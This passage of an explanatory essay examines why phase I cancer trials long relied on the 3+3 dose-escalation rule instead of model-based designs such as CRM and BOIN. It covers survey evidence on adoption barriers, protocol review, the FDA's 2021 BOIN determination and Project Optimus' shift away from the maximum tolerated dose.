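Respondents most often recognised three obstacles: a lack of suitable training (57%), chief investigators' preference for the 3+3 (53%), and limited resources for designing a study before it has funding (50%). Many also mentioned having to design studies quickly and having few chances to apply what they had learned. More than 20% thought that regulators preferred the 3+3. Love and colleagues concluded that no single barrier stood out.

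The order of the top three means very little. With 79 respondents, each percentage would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way even if the sample were random. The questions also differed. In the questionnaire, which Love and colleagues later presented in full, respondents reported *how often* an investigator's preference was a barrier, and 53% answered "always" or "often". For training and resources, they said whether they *agreed* that there was a barrier. Someone could agree that poor training is a barrier even if it had rarely stopped them from using a model.

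The sample is a bigger problem, because more than half of the replies came from people who had signed up for a workshop on the subject. Love and colleagues acknowledge that people who already knew about model-based designs may have been more likely to reply. The survey also grew out of a campaign to promote these designs. *Addressing the barriers to implementing model based designs in dose escalation studies* (Cornelius and Bond, 2015) describes a December 2014 meeting that aimed to agree on a strategy for promoting them and led to a working group on the barriers. Cornelius is also an author of the survey. An investigator who was content with the 3+3 had little reason to register for the workshop, so the survey probably underestimates how many people thought the old rule was good enough.

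### Knowing the next dose in advance

Jaki, Clive and Weir (2013), in *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer*, suggest that the 3+3 may have survived only because it is easy to explain. They grade rule-based designs "good" and model-based designs "poor" for how easily they can be explained without technical language. The grades are their own judgement, but the difference is easy to see. Under a 3+3, a doctor can tell colleagues before the results come in that if none of three patients has a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT), the next group will get a higher dose. This takes no calculation, and many teams have run 3+3 trials without a statistician.

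A CRM trial is much harder to predict because each recommendation depends on the results at every dose so far. Each group of three patients can have zero, one, two or three DLTs, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible histories after three groups and about a million after ten. No clinician can keep all of these in mind, which helps to explain why so many call the method a black box.

Yap, Billingham and colleagues (2017) offer a fairly simple remedy in *Dose Transition Pathways*. Before the trial, the statistician runs the model on every possible result for the first few groups and lists the dose it would recommend for each result. They did this for Viola, a trial of two drugs in patients whose leukaemia had returned after a transplant. The list for the first three groups had 52 distinct paths, because the trial would stop early on some of them.

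A list like this lets doctors find surprises before any patient is at risk. Suppose none of the first three Viola patients has a DLT at the starting dose, but two of the next three do at the dose above. Under a 3+3, the doctors would go back to the starting dose. The Viola model drops two levels, to the dose below the starting one. The doctors accepted the model's recommendations on when to raise and lower the dose, but not on when to stop the trial. They did not want to end it for toxicity before anyone had tried the lowest level, which consisted of just one of the two drugs. The statisticians adjusted the stopping rule until it matched the doctors' judgement, then ran the simulations again to check that the design still performed well.

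But doctors can see what a model will do and still find it strange. *Implementing the EffTox dose-finding design in the Matchpoint trial* describes a trial whose model weighed patients' responses to treatment as well as toxicity. In one of its examples, all three patients at the third dose have toxicity without a response, so the next three take the second dose. If none of these three has either toxicity or a response, the model recommends returning to the third dose for the next patients. If one of them responds and none has toxicity, it recommends going down to the first dose. This is plausible, since a response at the second dose is some reason to hope that a lower and safer dose will also work, but a doctor could easily object. The Matchpoint team found lists of the model's recommendations very useful, but admitted that some could seem counter-intuitive.

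Doctors can overrule the model, since its recommendation is only advice, but Love and colleagues report that in their experience clinicians often worry that they cannot. In the leukaemia trial where the CRM recommended twelve times the dose just tested, the investigators refused. Being able to overrule the model is a good answer to the fear of losing control, but a weaker one to the complaint that the model is a black box. Yap and colleagues point out that repeated overruling would undermine confidence in the model, and a team that expects to overrule it often may reasonably question whether to use one.

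The 3+3 is also less transparent than it looks, because clinicians do not always follow it strictly. According to Love and colleagues, they often informally take into account the results at lower doses and their experience of earlier trials. They are using judgement to do some of what a CRM does by calculation, and nobody can check that judgement in advance.

Transparency is probably part of the explanation. Jaki found that 22 of the 23 units running early trials knew Simon's two-stage design, a method for phase II trials that dates from 1989, a year before the CRM. It too came from a statistician, but the team using it only has to count how many patients respond and compare the total with limits worked out beforehand. So the units were open to statistical ideas, but they seem to have been more open to those that ended in a number they could look up. BOIN also works this way, but its slow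 start suggests that a simple table was not enough to displace the 3+3 quickly.

### Habit and bad experiences

A doctor who began running phase I cancer trials in the late 2000s would rarely have seen any design other than the 3+3. Jaki and colleagues quote a figure of 96.7% for the share of phase I cancer trials published in 2007 and 2008 that used it. The rule fits in one paragraph of a trial protocol, and a team can copy that paragraph from its last trial.

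A CRM protocol requires many more decisions. The Viola team had to choose a target rate (20%) and guess the toxicity of seven dose levels. They also had to decide how much weight to give those guesses, whether to allow skipping doses when raising or lowering the dose, and when to stop the trial. They chose to stop if there was more than a 72% chance that the true DLT rate at the lowest dose exceeded 30%. Few doctors would have a sense of whether 72% is the right number, and few published trials could guide them. Love and colleagues found some explanatory papers on the CRM, but little practical training that covered a trial from beginning to end.

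Clinicians may also distrust guessing toxicity rates before a trial whose purpose is to find them. Love and colleagues say many believe the model needs information that only the trial can supply. The worry has some basis, since Hinsley found that with only three dose levels, poor initial guesses could make the CRM less accurate than the 3+3.

Lack of familiarity cannot be the whole explanation. Of the people Love and colleagues surveyed, 53% said they always or often considered an alternative to rule-based designs, at a time when around 6% of trials used a model. The respondents were unusually interested in the subject, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is so wide that many people must have considered a model and decided against it.

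In the survey, 16% of respondents reported a poor experience with an alternative design, and the most common theme in the written comments was that a model-based trial had turned out slower or larger than a typical 3+3. But according to *A new pragmatic design for dose escalation in phase 1 clinical trials*, van Brummelen and colleagues compared published trials in 2016 and found that model-based ones were shorter and needed fewer patients than rule-based ones. The comparison included 161 rule-based trials but only 11 model-based ones, and the teams that chose a model may have been more experienced or had easier drugs to test. Neither source settles which approach is faster or needs fewer patients. The answer probably varies with the design, since a CRM that treats patients one at a time and runs to a fixed total can easily need more patients than a 3+3 that stops early.

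Love and colleagues think the disappointed teams had expected the wrong benefit. Statisticians call model-based designs "efficient", which clinicians take to mean a smaller or faster trial. The main benefit is a more accurate dose, and any savings in time and money come in later trials. A team that wanted a quick phase I trial could therefore be disappointed even if the design worked as the statisticians intended.

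Other complaints were about one of the CRM's strengths, that it treats most patients near the target dose. Because this leaves few patients at other doses, some respondents said they got too little data on how the drug's effects on the body changed with dose, or on biomarkers, which are measurable signs of those effects. A 3+3 treats at least three patients at every dose on the way up. Their data add little if the trial's only purpose is to find the maximum tolerated dose (MTD), but may be quite valuable to investigators who also want to learn how the drug works.

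### Design work before the grant

Much of the extra work of using a CRM has to happen before the team applies for a grant, so there is no grant yet to pay for it. The team has to choose the settings, simulate the trial under several scenarios, show the results to the doctors, and often repeat the process. Wilson, Biggs and colleagues (2021), in *Costs and staffing resource requirements for adaptive clinical trials*, explain that the institution typically covers the work done up to the application, and the funder covers most of what comes after. A team that picks the 3+3 avoids nearly all of this early work.

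Dimairo and colleagues heard a similar complaint in interviews with 27 people, most of them in Britain, who worked on or assessed clinical trials. The interviews were about using adaptive designs, in which the team changes parts of the trial based on results so far, in large, late-stage trials. The obstacles they named included a lack of time for design work and of "bridge funding", money to support staff between grants.

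Once a trial has its grant, the added cost of an adaptive design may be modest. Wilson and colleagues asked seven British trials units to estimate the staff needed for five trials, each in an ordinary and an adaptive version. In four, the adaptive version needed a median of 2% to 4% more staff time in total, and 9% to 17% more from statisticians. In the fifth, it needed 26.5% more in total, because the trial could last longer.

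These figures are only a rough guide to phase I cancer trials, because none of the five examples was one and the estimates count only grant-funded posts, which leaves out the early design work. The percentages could also be much higher for a small trial. If a 3+3 needs almost no statistician time, even a few weeks of work on a CRM is a large increase.

The work continues during the trial. *Determining drug dose in the era of targeted therapies* points out that with a model-based design, the team can't know the next patient's dose until it has entered the earlier results. Some respondents with poor experiences said this need for up-to-date data had slowed their decisions. But a 3+3 team also has to wait for three patients' results before moving on, so the extra delay comes from entering and checking the data and running the analysis.

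Planning can remove part of that delay. With lists of pathways, the Viola statisticians could update the model twice during the trial instead of eight times. The lists also show when the team doesn't need to wait for every patient's result. If one of the first three Viola patients has a DLT, the next group takes a lower dose. If the first two patients in that group both have DLTs, the model's recommended dose drops again whatever happens to the third, so the team can start enrolling the next group straight away.

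Model-based trials can also get money through the usual channels. *TRAFIC*, a phase I/II trial in rheumatoid arthritis, planned to use a Bayesian model and won funding from Britain's Medical Research Council, though one success doesn't show how many teams never applied. In Love and colleagues' survey, 25 of 30 chief investigators said they had access to suitable statistical support, so these respondents probably lacked time and experience more than statisticians.

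### Hundreds of methods, little software

Statisticians meanwhile kept inventing designs. Of the 491 new or extended designs in Riviere and colleagues' review, more than 60% (about 300) were model-based and under 10% were rule-based, nearly the reverse of what investigators were using. Only 14 trials in the 2020 to 2022 count used a model-based design.

Much of this work was hard for a trial team to use. Among papers that proposed or adjusted a design, or presented software for one, Riviere and colleagues found that the share offering code or some other tool rose from about 30% in 2010 to about 50% in recent years. The 50% includes papers whose authors only promised to send the code on request. About 96% of the papers in the review came from statistical journals, which few doctors read, although the reviewers had mainly searched those journals.

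A lack of software cannot explain why so few teams used the CRM itself, because free packages for it had existed since at least 2012. Yet when Love and colleagues asked 30 statisticians whether they had software for alternatives to rule-based designs, eight said no and six did not know. Some of these 14 may have wanted a commercial program or a package for a more complicated design. Others had probably not heard of the free packages, which would again be a training problem.

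The number of new designs may even have made the choice harder. Love and colleagues say that picking the right one for a particular trial is difficult even with a statistician's advice, and some of their respondents asked for a consensus on which model-based approach to use. Doctors who wanted a rule-based design could simply ask for the 3+3, while those who wanted something better had to choose among hundreds of designs.

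Better guidance has appeared since. Wheeler and colleagues published a guide for teams planning a CRM trial in 2019, almost thirty years after the CRM was introduced. It includes a list of software and template text for protocols.

### Who pays for a poor dose?

The people who choose a phase I design rarely face the consequences of a poor dose. A university team finishes its trial, recommends a dose and publishes the result. If the dose is too low, the drug may do badly in phase II or III, years later and often on someone else's budget. Even then, it's hard to show that the dose was the cause. But the phase I team has to do the extra work of a better design at the start.

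Everyone involved in a trial will notice if too high a dose seriously harms a patient, and an investigator who used an unfamiliar model may have to defend that choice. At the time, nobody can see the harm done by a dose that is too low. This difference would make a cautious, familiar rule attractive even to someone who accepted the statisticians' case against it.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Neither British survey asked about blame or about who pays for later failures. The closest evidence comes from Dimairo and colleagues, who found some anxiety that stopping a trial early could affect researchers' employment contracts. Their finding concerned large, late-stage trials, but it suggests that how institutions pay staff can affect which designs the staff welcome.

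A drug company that develops its own product has much more reason to care about the dose, because it also pays for the later trials. Jaki cites an estimate that 59% of confirmatory cancer trials fail, and lists an imprecise MTD among the suspected reasons. By 2017, model-based designs were standard for raising doses in early cancer trials at AstraZeneca, Roche and Boehringer Ingelheim. AstraZeneca had used them in all such trials since 2014. Love and colleagues say that companies switched because inaccurate doses from 3+3 trials had led to failures in phases II and III.

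The companies had a good motive, but it is less clear that they were right about the cause. Three of the paper's authors worked at these companies, and the paper includes no figures on how many failures a better dose would have prevented. Jaki also cites a study of drugs of all kinds registered between 1980 and 1999. After registration, 21% needed a dose change, and 79% of those changes were reductions for safety. Since the 3+3 tends to select doses that are too low, replacing it with a CRM would not obviously have prevented many of those reductions.

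The companies told their staff to use a model and gave them a lot of practical help to do so. AstraZeneca ran an education programme, gave its teams standard simulation software, and worked out the possible scenarios before each meeting about raising a dose. Roche built a software package, crmPack, now free for others to use, and held joint meetings for statisticians and doctors. Boehringer Ingelheim set up a group of expert statisticians, trained non-statisticians, and wrote template protocols and programs. These steps dealt with most of the obstacles that academic teams described, but because each company took several at once, nobody can say which mattered most. A company can also adopt one design as the standard for all its trials, while a university unit has to persuade one investigator at a time.

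Most companies had not abandoned the 3+3 by the early 2020s, when industry trials still used it about as often as academic trials did. Paying for the later trials was clearly not enough to make a company switch. Company size may be part of the reason. AstraZeneca, Roche and Boehringer Ingelheim run many early trials and can spread the cost of software, templates and training across all of them. A company with one or two drugs would bear nearly the whole cost for a single trial, much as a university unit would. It may also hope to sell its drug to a larger company before phase III, in which case it too would leave someone else to pay for a poor dose.

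## What part did regulators and protocol reviewers play?

In the United States, the FDA, an ethics board and a scientific committee at the hospital usually have to accept a phase I cancer trial's protocol before the trial can start. None of them appears to have insisted on the 3+3. But a 3+3 protocol has much less for them to check than a CRM protocol, and the FDA did not formally declare any of the newer phase I designs fit for purpose until December 2021.

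### What regulators asked for

More than 20% of the people Love and colleagues surveyed believed that regulators preferred the 3+3, and about as many thought regulators knew too little about the alternatives. Respondents cited lack of training much more often, but these answers still suggest that some teams avoided model-based designs because they expected difficulty with regulators.

The belief was mostly mistaken. Love and colleagues point out that British regulators endorse other designs, and that the 2007 European guideline on first-in-human trials does not prescribe a particular design. The sponsor (the company or institution responsible for a trial) has to describe and justify its design when it applies for authorisation, whether or not the design is model-based.

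An employee of Britain's national medicines regulator, O'Kane, even helped to write a guide to flexible trials. *Three steps to writing adaptive study protocols* (Lorch, O'Kane and Taubel, 2014) gives templates from early-phase trials that had been authorised in Britain. If the protocol states in advance what the team may change and within what limits, the team can make those changes without returning to the regulator or the ethics committee. The guide is not specific to cancer, but the approach suits a CRM, whose protocol already explains how the dose will change as results come in.

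According to *Determining drug dose in the era of targeted therapies*, by 2022 the FDA also held that model-based designs are more likely than the 3+3 to recommend the correct maximum tolerated dose (MTD) and give more patients an appropriate dose. FDA staff had already helped to write the 2016 article that proposed abandoning the 3+3.

Even so, an investigator who knew that regulators allowed a CRM might not know how much justification they would want. Love and colleagues urged regulators to make their position clear to doctors and statisticians. They also report that health authorities and ethics boards readily accept model-based designs, but that evidence comes from large drug companies with expert statisticians. A university team submitting its first CRM might have a harder time. Nobody appears to have counted how often reviewers delayed or rejected such protocols, so it is hard to say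 how much of the fear was justified.

### What a reviewer has to check

Reviewers do much of the same work for every trial design. They check the reasons for the starting dose, the size of the dose steps, the definition of a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT), and how long the team will watch each group of patients before treating the next. The ethics board concentrates on whether the risks are reasonable and whether the consent form explains them honestly. The scientific committee asks whether the trial can answer its question. The FDA has 30 days to object to a new drug's first trial. US regulations make the safety and rights of participants its main concern in phase I, and make the quality of the science a formal objective of its review only in phases II and III. A rule that tends to stop at too low a dose is therefore unlikely to draw an objection at this stage.

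A CRM protocol adds a good deal to the common list.

| Reviewer's question | 3+3 protocol | CRM protocol |
|---|---|---|
| How much toxicity is acceptable? | No explicit target | A target rate, with reasons |
| How does the team choose the next dose? | A paragraph of counting rules | A curve, initial guesses for each dose, and the weight those guesses carry |
| Can the dose jump? | One level at a time | Limits on skipping doses, and who may overrule the model |
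| When does the trial end? | When the rule identifies an MTD or the lowest dose fails | A sample size, and stopping rules based on probabilities |
| How well does the design work? | Usually left to precedent | Simulations of several scenarios |
| Who runs it? | Anyone who can count DLTs | A statistician with software and up-to-date data |

Few members of an ethics board could judge the entries in the last column without help. Love and colleagues recommend training for ethics committees and funders, and statistical review of every phase I application. The burden grows when a trial runs at several hospitals, since each may have its own board with its own questions. Standard documents help keep review quick, so CTEP, the US National Cancer Institute's programme for testing new cancer treatments, tells investigators to keep every section of its protocol template, even those that do not apply.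 A familiar rule like the 3+3 fits easily into this review system.

*Scientific review of phase I protocols with novel dose-escalation designs* (Iasonos, Gönen and Bosl, 2015) considers how much information is needed for such a review. Love and colleagues recommend it as a guide to which operating characteristics a protocol should summarise, so that doctors and scientists as well as statisticians can evaluate the design. Iasonos and Wages (2020) cite the article in *Impact of model complexity on adaptive dose-finding methods* and list three things a protocol's simulations should show: how accurately the design finds the right dose, which dose levels patients will receive, and how aggressively the dose will rise. A reviewer can judge all three without following the design's algebra.

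The simulations are only as informative as their scenarios, which the sponsor chooses. Iasonos and Wages describe a benchmark that helps show when those scenarios flatter a design. It estimates the best accuracy a design could reasonably reach, using information no real trial has: how each simulated patient would have reacted to every dose. Across 18 scenarios, a one-parameter CRM averaged 0.595 on an index of accuracy, about 91% of the benchmark's average of 0.655. If a protocol's design beats the benchmark, the design's settings probably favour the right answer in advance. For example, a design that always picks the third dose would look perfect in any scenario where the third dose is correct.

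### When the settings are wrong

Reviewers have good reason to examine a model's settings. Iasonos and O'Quigley reviewed 53 model-guided trials in 2014 and found serious problems in three. Iasonos and Wages trace these problems to cohort size, the initial guesses or the observation period. In one of the three, a trial of imatinib and docetaxel for prostate cancer, eight of the ten patients who received doses above the MTD had a DLT.

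Another of the three had ten dose levels, from 1 mg to 50 mg. The team had guessed a DLT rate of 30% at 50 mg, but only 5% at 25 mg and less at lower doses, so the model recommended 50 mg before anyone had received the drug. The investigators sensibly started at 1 mg and worked upwards, and none of the first 16 patients, who took up to 10 mg, had a DLT. The next two took 25 mg and both had one, after which the model recommended raising the dose to 40 mg.

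The initial guesses had made toxicity at 25 mg seem very unlikely, and two bad results were not enough to outweigh those guesses and 16 good results. Iasonos and Wages show that with different guesses, starting at a 30% chance of toxicity for the lowest dose, the model would have begun at 1 mg and never gone above 25 mg. A reviewer with no statistical training could have caught the problem by asking which dose the model would recommend for the first patient.

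A more elaborate model can fail in the opposite direction. Iasonos and Wages give the example of NeuSTART, a trial with five doses and a target DLT rate of 10%. None of three patients had a DLT at the first dose, and one of three did at the second. From then on, a two-parameter version of the CRM would have recommended the first dose for every later patient, even if none of them had a DLT. An ordinary reader couldn't tell this from the formula, but could see it in a printed list of what the model would recommend after each early result, like the one the Viola team made.

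### A table in the protocol

A model-assisted design makes such a list very short. The table below follows from Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' BOIN formulas, with a target DLT rate of 30% and patients joining in threes. Each entry is a number of DLTs.

| Patients so far at this dose | Go up | Stay | Go down | Go down and drop the dose for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 0–1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
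| 9 | 0–2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
| 12 | 0–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7 or more |

These four lines cover every decision about raising or lowering the dose, for up to 12 patients at any one dose. A doctor on an ethics board can read them and object to a particular entry. If raising the dose after two DLTs in nine patients seems too risky, the board can ask for a lower target rate. Investigators can't lose track of the rule partway through the trial, and an inspector can later check each decision against the table.

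Reviewers still have to decide whether the target rate suits the patients, whether the trial is large enough, and whether serious side effects are likely to appear after the observation period. The table does not help with these decisions, and reviewers of a 3+3 protocol also face the last two.

### What the FDA accepted in 2021

A fit-for-purpose determination is a statement by the FDA that a method is acceptable for a specific use in drug development. The FDA publishes these determinations to encourage wider use of the methods. Ying Yuan and J. Jack Lee, of the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, first met with the agency in September 2019 and applied for a determination for BOIN in March 2020.

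In *Statistical Review and Evaluation*, FDA statisticians Gao, Fernandes and Klein report finding technical errors in the mathematical derivation published in 2015. They sent the applicants three sets of questions between October 2020 and March 2021. The applicants answered each set within about two weeks and revised the derivation each time. The FDA made its determination in December 2021, 21 months after the application.

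The corrections hardly affected anyone using the standard design. Under one correction, teams lower the dose only when the observed rate is above the upper boundary, rather than at or above it. With a 30% target, that boundary is about 0.3585, and no realistic number of patients gives exactly that rate. The formulas for the two boundaries, which the software already used, stayed the same. The review mattered more for the general version of BOIN. The reviewers noted that if a team initially gives some possibilities more weight than others, the lower boundary can be above the upper one, which would make the rule unusable without a further correction.

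The determination covers the standard version, local BOIN, which treats a dose as equally likely at the start to be too low, on target or too high. It applies to trials that aim to find the MTD of a new drug. The FDA's *Determination Letter* warns that BOIN may be inaccurate for drug combinations, where toxicity may not rise steadily with the dose, and for treatments whose side effects appear late. It adds that other methods remain available and that BOIN's good results in simulations do not mean the other designs did badly. The letter therefore gives a team a strong answer to a reviewer who doubts BOIN's mathematics, but the team still has to show that BOIN suits its trial.

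Ananthakrishnan and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the determination had increased the use of BOIN, though they gave no figures. The determination can't explain much of the growth in published trials up to then, because most of the investigators who ran them must have chosen their designs before December 2021. Software is a more likely cause. By the time of the application, BOIN had a package for the statistical language R, a web application and a Windows program, and several cancer trials had used the design. The determination may have mattered more for trials that began later, but its effect is hard to separate from that of Project Optimus, which started in the same year.

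### The 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian methods

The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) covers a much wider range of designs. The agency published this draft guidance in January. According to its announcement, the FDA had promised industry such a draft during negotiations over the fees that companies pay for drug reviews. The guidance mainly discusses using Bayesian methods to draw trials' primary conclusions about whether drugs are safe and effective, but it includes a section on finding doses in oncology.

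Mukherjee (2026), in *Bayesian Approaches in Drug Development*, lists the designs in that section. For finding the MTD, the FDA describes five:

- the CRM
- the Bayesian logistic regression model, a two-parameter relative of the CRM
- BOIN
- mTPI and mTPI-2, which, like BOIN, compare toxicity at the current dose with a range around the target

Boehringer Ingelheim already used the second of these as its standard, although it belongs to the family of two-parameter models that Iasonos and Wages criticise. The 3+3's absence from the list is no sign of disapproval, because the 3+3 isn't a Bayesian design.

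The draft cites two designs for finding a dose with a good balance of benefit and harm. EffTox produced the Matchpoint trial's sometimes puzzling recommendations. BOIN12 combines benefit and toxicity into a single score and, like BOIN, gives investigators a table of decisions. The 2021 determination does not cover BOIN12.

Mukherjee mainly objects that the FDA's oncology section names these two designs without explaining how sponsors should test them or what results reviewers should expect. Mukherjee wants sponsors to simulate each design and report how often it picks the dose with the best balance and how often it gives patients too much. The simulations should include cases where the best dose is well below the MTD and cases where no dose is acceptable. Mukherjee also asks the FDA to say plainly that the usual limit on the chance of declaring a useless drug effective (a false positive)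 makes no sense for a trial that only looks for a dose.

The complaint is fair, because these designs can be very sensitive to their assumptions. Iasonos and Wages cite results for EffTox in which the chance of selecting a particular dose fell from 82% to 14% when the assumed link between benefit and toxicity changed. A reviewer who saw only the first figure would be badly misled. In the FDA's defence, dose-finding is a side topic in this draft, and the agency had already issued separate guidance on choosing cancer drug doses in August 2024.

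The draft is not binding, and the FDA marked it "not for implementation". It was still a draft in mid-November 2026, when Mukherjee's appraisal appeared.

### Did the FDA give oncology a pass?

A more serious charge against the FDA is that for years it rarely pressed cancer drug developers on whether the MTD was the right dose. In 1994 it adopted an international guideline that companies should collect data on how a drug's effects change with the dose. These data were meant to identify a suitable starting dose, and a dose beyond which more of the drug was unlikely to help or would cause unacceptable side effects. Precision Oncology News' *FDA Guiding Industry to Optimize Cancer Drug Dosing in Precision Oncology Era* quotes Mark Ratain, a specialist in cancer drug dosing at the University of Chicago, who said that the agency's oncology regulators never followed through and "basically gave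 oncology a pass". He said this was because they wanted the drugs quickly and wrongly believed that more of a drug was better.

Brian Heiss, an FDA clinical reviewer who worked on Project Optimus, acknowledged to Precision Oncology News that most cancer drug development was still stuck in the "more is better" thinking of the chemotherapy era. Randomised comparisons of doses had been less common in oncology than in other fields. The agency was aware of the problem. AgencyIQ's *FDA proposes guidance for dose optimization in oncology trials* describes workshops on dose optimization in 2015, 2016 and 2017, the first of which the FDA held with the American Association for Cancer Research. The workshops did not require companies to change their trials.

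The case for leniency is that people with advanced cancer may die before a better-studied drug reaches them. Lesley Seymour, of the Canadian Cancer Trials Group, said that researchers had talked for 10 to 20 years about randomising patients between doses, but that patients and physicians had pushed back because they feared delay. Companies also gain from speed, since a drug that reaches the market sooner has more time under patent, but the patients' reason is a good one. If a drug is the first to work against a fatal cancer, a year's delay could easily do more harm than a dose that is somewhat too high. Doctors can lower a patient's dose, although Heiss noted that companies may have learned little about how well the lower doses work.

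This defence is weaker for many newer drugs. Patients may take them for months or years, so side effects bearable for a few weeks become a serious burden. Several companies often develop drugs against the same target, and a patient who already has one effective option loses less by waiting for the next. Urgency can be a reason to approve a drug before its dose is settled, but it is a weaker reason to leave the dose unsettled after approval, when patients can already get the drug.

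Ratain therefore seems largely right about what the FDA failed to ask for, though many patients and doctors shared the agency's priorities. The FDA's leniency may also have helped the 3+3 survive. If the agency was likely to approve a drug at any dose patients could tolerate, a company had little regulatory reason to pay for a more precise estimate of the MTD, and even less to study lower doses.

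## Why did the FDA launch Project Optimus, and what does it ask for?

The FDA started Project Optimus in 2021 to change how companies choose doses for cancer drugs. Statisticians had spent thirty years offering better ways to find the maximum tolerated dose (MTD), but the FDA objected that the MTD is the wrong dose to look for with many newer drugs. A company could replace the 3+3 with a well-designed CRM and still not satisfy the agency, because a CRM that uses only toxicity data also estimates the MTD.

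### Why the MTD suited chemotherapy

The MTD dates from the era of cytotoxic chemotherapy, when doctors expected a higher dose to work better. The FDA's *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024), the programme's main guidance document, adds that these drugs act on healthy cells as well as tumours, so effective doses are close to dangerous ones. Patients and doctors accepted severe side effects because they had no effective alternative. Treatment was also fairly short, so counting dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs) in the first cycle alone gave a reasonable indication of the side effects that would follow.

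### Where newer drugs differ

Ibrutinib, a drug for chronic lymphocytic leukaemia that blocks the enzyme BTK, shows that a targeted drug's benefit may level off at a low dose. *Determining drug dose in the era of targeted therapies* reports that in ibrutinib's first trial, every dose from 2.5 to 12.5 mg per kilogram occupied more than 95% of patients' BTK, and response rates were similar across those doses. The approved dose is 420 mg a day, or 6 mg per kilogram for a 70-kilogram patient, which is more than twice the lowest of those doses. In a later pilot study, BTK occupancy stayed about the same when patients went from 420 mg to 280 mg and then to 140 mg.

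A dose that blocks the enzyme may not control the leukaemia, and some targeted drugs do seem to work better at higher doses. In the first trial of venetoclax, another leukaemia drug, 58% of patients on less than 400 mg a day were alive without progression at 15 months, compared with 69% on 400 mg and 77% on more. Patients on at least 150 mg of idelalisib twice a day went a median of 32 months without progression, compared with 7 months on lower doses. These patients weren't randomly assigned to doses, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. But an analysis of 683 patients in 24 phase I trials found that those on lower doses of targeted drugs did no worse than the rest. A plateau in benefit below the MTD is probably common, but a company can't assume that its own drug has one.

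Patients also take many of these drugs for months or years, and side effects in the first cycle are a poor guide to how well they will tolerate long-term treatment. *BE-BOIN* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 36 trials of targeted drugs in which 57% of severe (grade 3 or 4) toxicities appeared after the first cycle. The drugs may not become more toxic with time, because even if the risk were the same in every cycle, patients who stayed for three cycles would have more than half of their toxicities after the first. But even with a constant 10% risk of severe toxicity per cycle, a dose would look mild in a phase I trial, and 72% of patients who took it for twelve cycles would have at least one severe toxicity.

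Milder side effects, which most definitions of a DLT leave out, can also lead a patient to give up a drug after months of treatment, so a dose that is too high can reduce the benefit as well as add harm. In one trial of ibrutinib, cancer progressed sooner in patients who missed eight or more days in a row than in those who missed fewer, although the patients who missed more doses may have been sicker to begin with.

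In Li and colleagues' review of trials published from 2020 to 2022, 48% of the dose-escalation trials did not reach an MTD. The FDA notes that companies then often take the highest dose they tested into later trials. That dose depends on the range the investigators chose to test, which has little to do with how much of the drug patients need.

The FDA also suspected that high doses of PI3K inhibitors, a class of drugs for blood cancers, had shortened some patients' lives. Companies had based the doses largely on the MTD. The Cancer Letter's *Oncologists, advocates, FDA call for an end to MTD* (2022) reports that FDA officials said this may have contributed to worse survival among patients who took the drugs in large trials. This explanation does not fit the whole class very well. The recommended dose of duvelisib was a third of its MTD, and that of umbralisib was 800 mg a day against an MTD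 of 1,200 mg, yet umbralisib's maker withdrew it from the market after the survival concerns emerged. A dose below the MTD may also be too high, or the drug itself may be the problem, and only a comparison of doses could show which is true.

### A better search for the wrong dose

One scenario that Iasonos and colleagues simulated helps separate the statisticians' objection from the FDA's. The true DLT rate across its five doses rose from 6% at the first to 13% at the third and 25%, the target, at the fifth.

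Suppose the drug shrinks tumours in 10%, 25%, 40%, 40% and 40% of patients at those five doses. The third dose then works as well as the fifth and causes about half as many DLTs. Choosing the fifth dose counts as a success in the simulation but is a mistake by the FDA's new standard. The CRM makes that mistake nearly twice as often as the 3+3 because it is better at finding the MTD.

This does not justify the 3+3, which stops early by chance and treats too few patients at each dose to show that the benefit has levelled off. If the response rate were still rising at the fifth dose, stopping early would deprive patients of a better treatment. Giving the CRM a lower target rate would not solve the problem either, because the right target would depend on where the benefit levels off, and toxicity data don't show that.

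Under Project Optimus, the MTD is only the upper limit of the range in which companies search for a dose. Investigators still need a good estimate of it to know which doses are too dangerous to study further. The FDA also says statistical models can help a company decide which doses to compare.

### Doses that came down after approval

By 2021, the first approved doses of several cancer drugs had turned out to be higher than many patients needed. The FDA approved cabazitaxel in 2010 at 25 mg per square metre of body surface, and required the company to test a lower dose because of infections and damage to blood cells. In 2017, after seeing the results, the agency cut the recommended dose to 20 mg. Cabazitaxel is a cytotoxic chemotherapy, so the problem was not confined to newer types of drug.

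Ceritinib, the lung cancer drug that most patients could not keep taking at the MTD, followed a similar course. The FDA approved it in 2014 at 750 mg a day on an empty stomach and required a study of different doses with and without food. In 2017 the recommended dose became 450 mg a day with food. The body absorbs more ceritinib after a meal, so patients' exposure to the drug fell by less than the 40% cut in dose.

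Zettler (2024), in *Dose Optimization of Targeted Therapies for Oncologic Indications*, describes a case where the company acted without an FDA order. Niraparib, a drug for ovarian cancer, reached the market in 2017 at 300 mg a day, the MTD from a trial that used accelerated titration and the 3+3. In the main trial behind the approval, 69% of the patients on niraparib had to go down to 200 mg because of side effects, and 35% then had to go down again to 100 mg. The FDA's reviewers knew this but accepted 300 mg because the drug worked so well, and they relied on the label's instructions to doctors for reducing the dose.

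The company later found that the patients most at risk of a dangerous fall in platelets, the blood cells that help clotting, weighed less than 77 kilograms or had low platelet counts at the start. Patients who had moved to a lower dose went about as long without progression as those who stayed on 300 mg, but this comparison favoured the lower-dose group because patients had to stay on the drug for some time before anyone could lower their dose. In 2020 the recommended starting dose became 200 mg for patients with either risk factor. No new trial supported the change, and the argument that the lower dose was safer was much stronger than the evidence that it worked as well.

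Sometimes doctors changed the dose themselves. The labelled dose of regorafenib, a colorectal cancer drug approved in 2012, is 160 mg a day, which was also an MTD from a 3+3 trial. In reDOS, a randomised trial of 123 patients, some started at 80 mg a day and raised the daily dose by 40 mg each week. They were more likely to begin a third cycle of treatment than those who started at 160 mg, and time to progression was similar. The label did not change, but influential US treatment guidelines added the gradual schedule in 2018, and the share of patients who started this way more than doubled. Zettler also cites a survey of 119 oncologists, 87% of whom had started patients below a labelled dose.

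### What does the figure of 71.4% measure?

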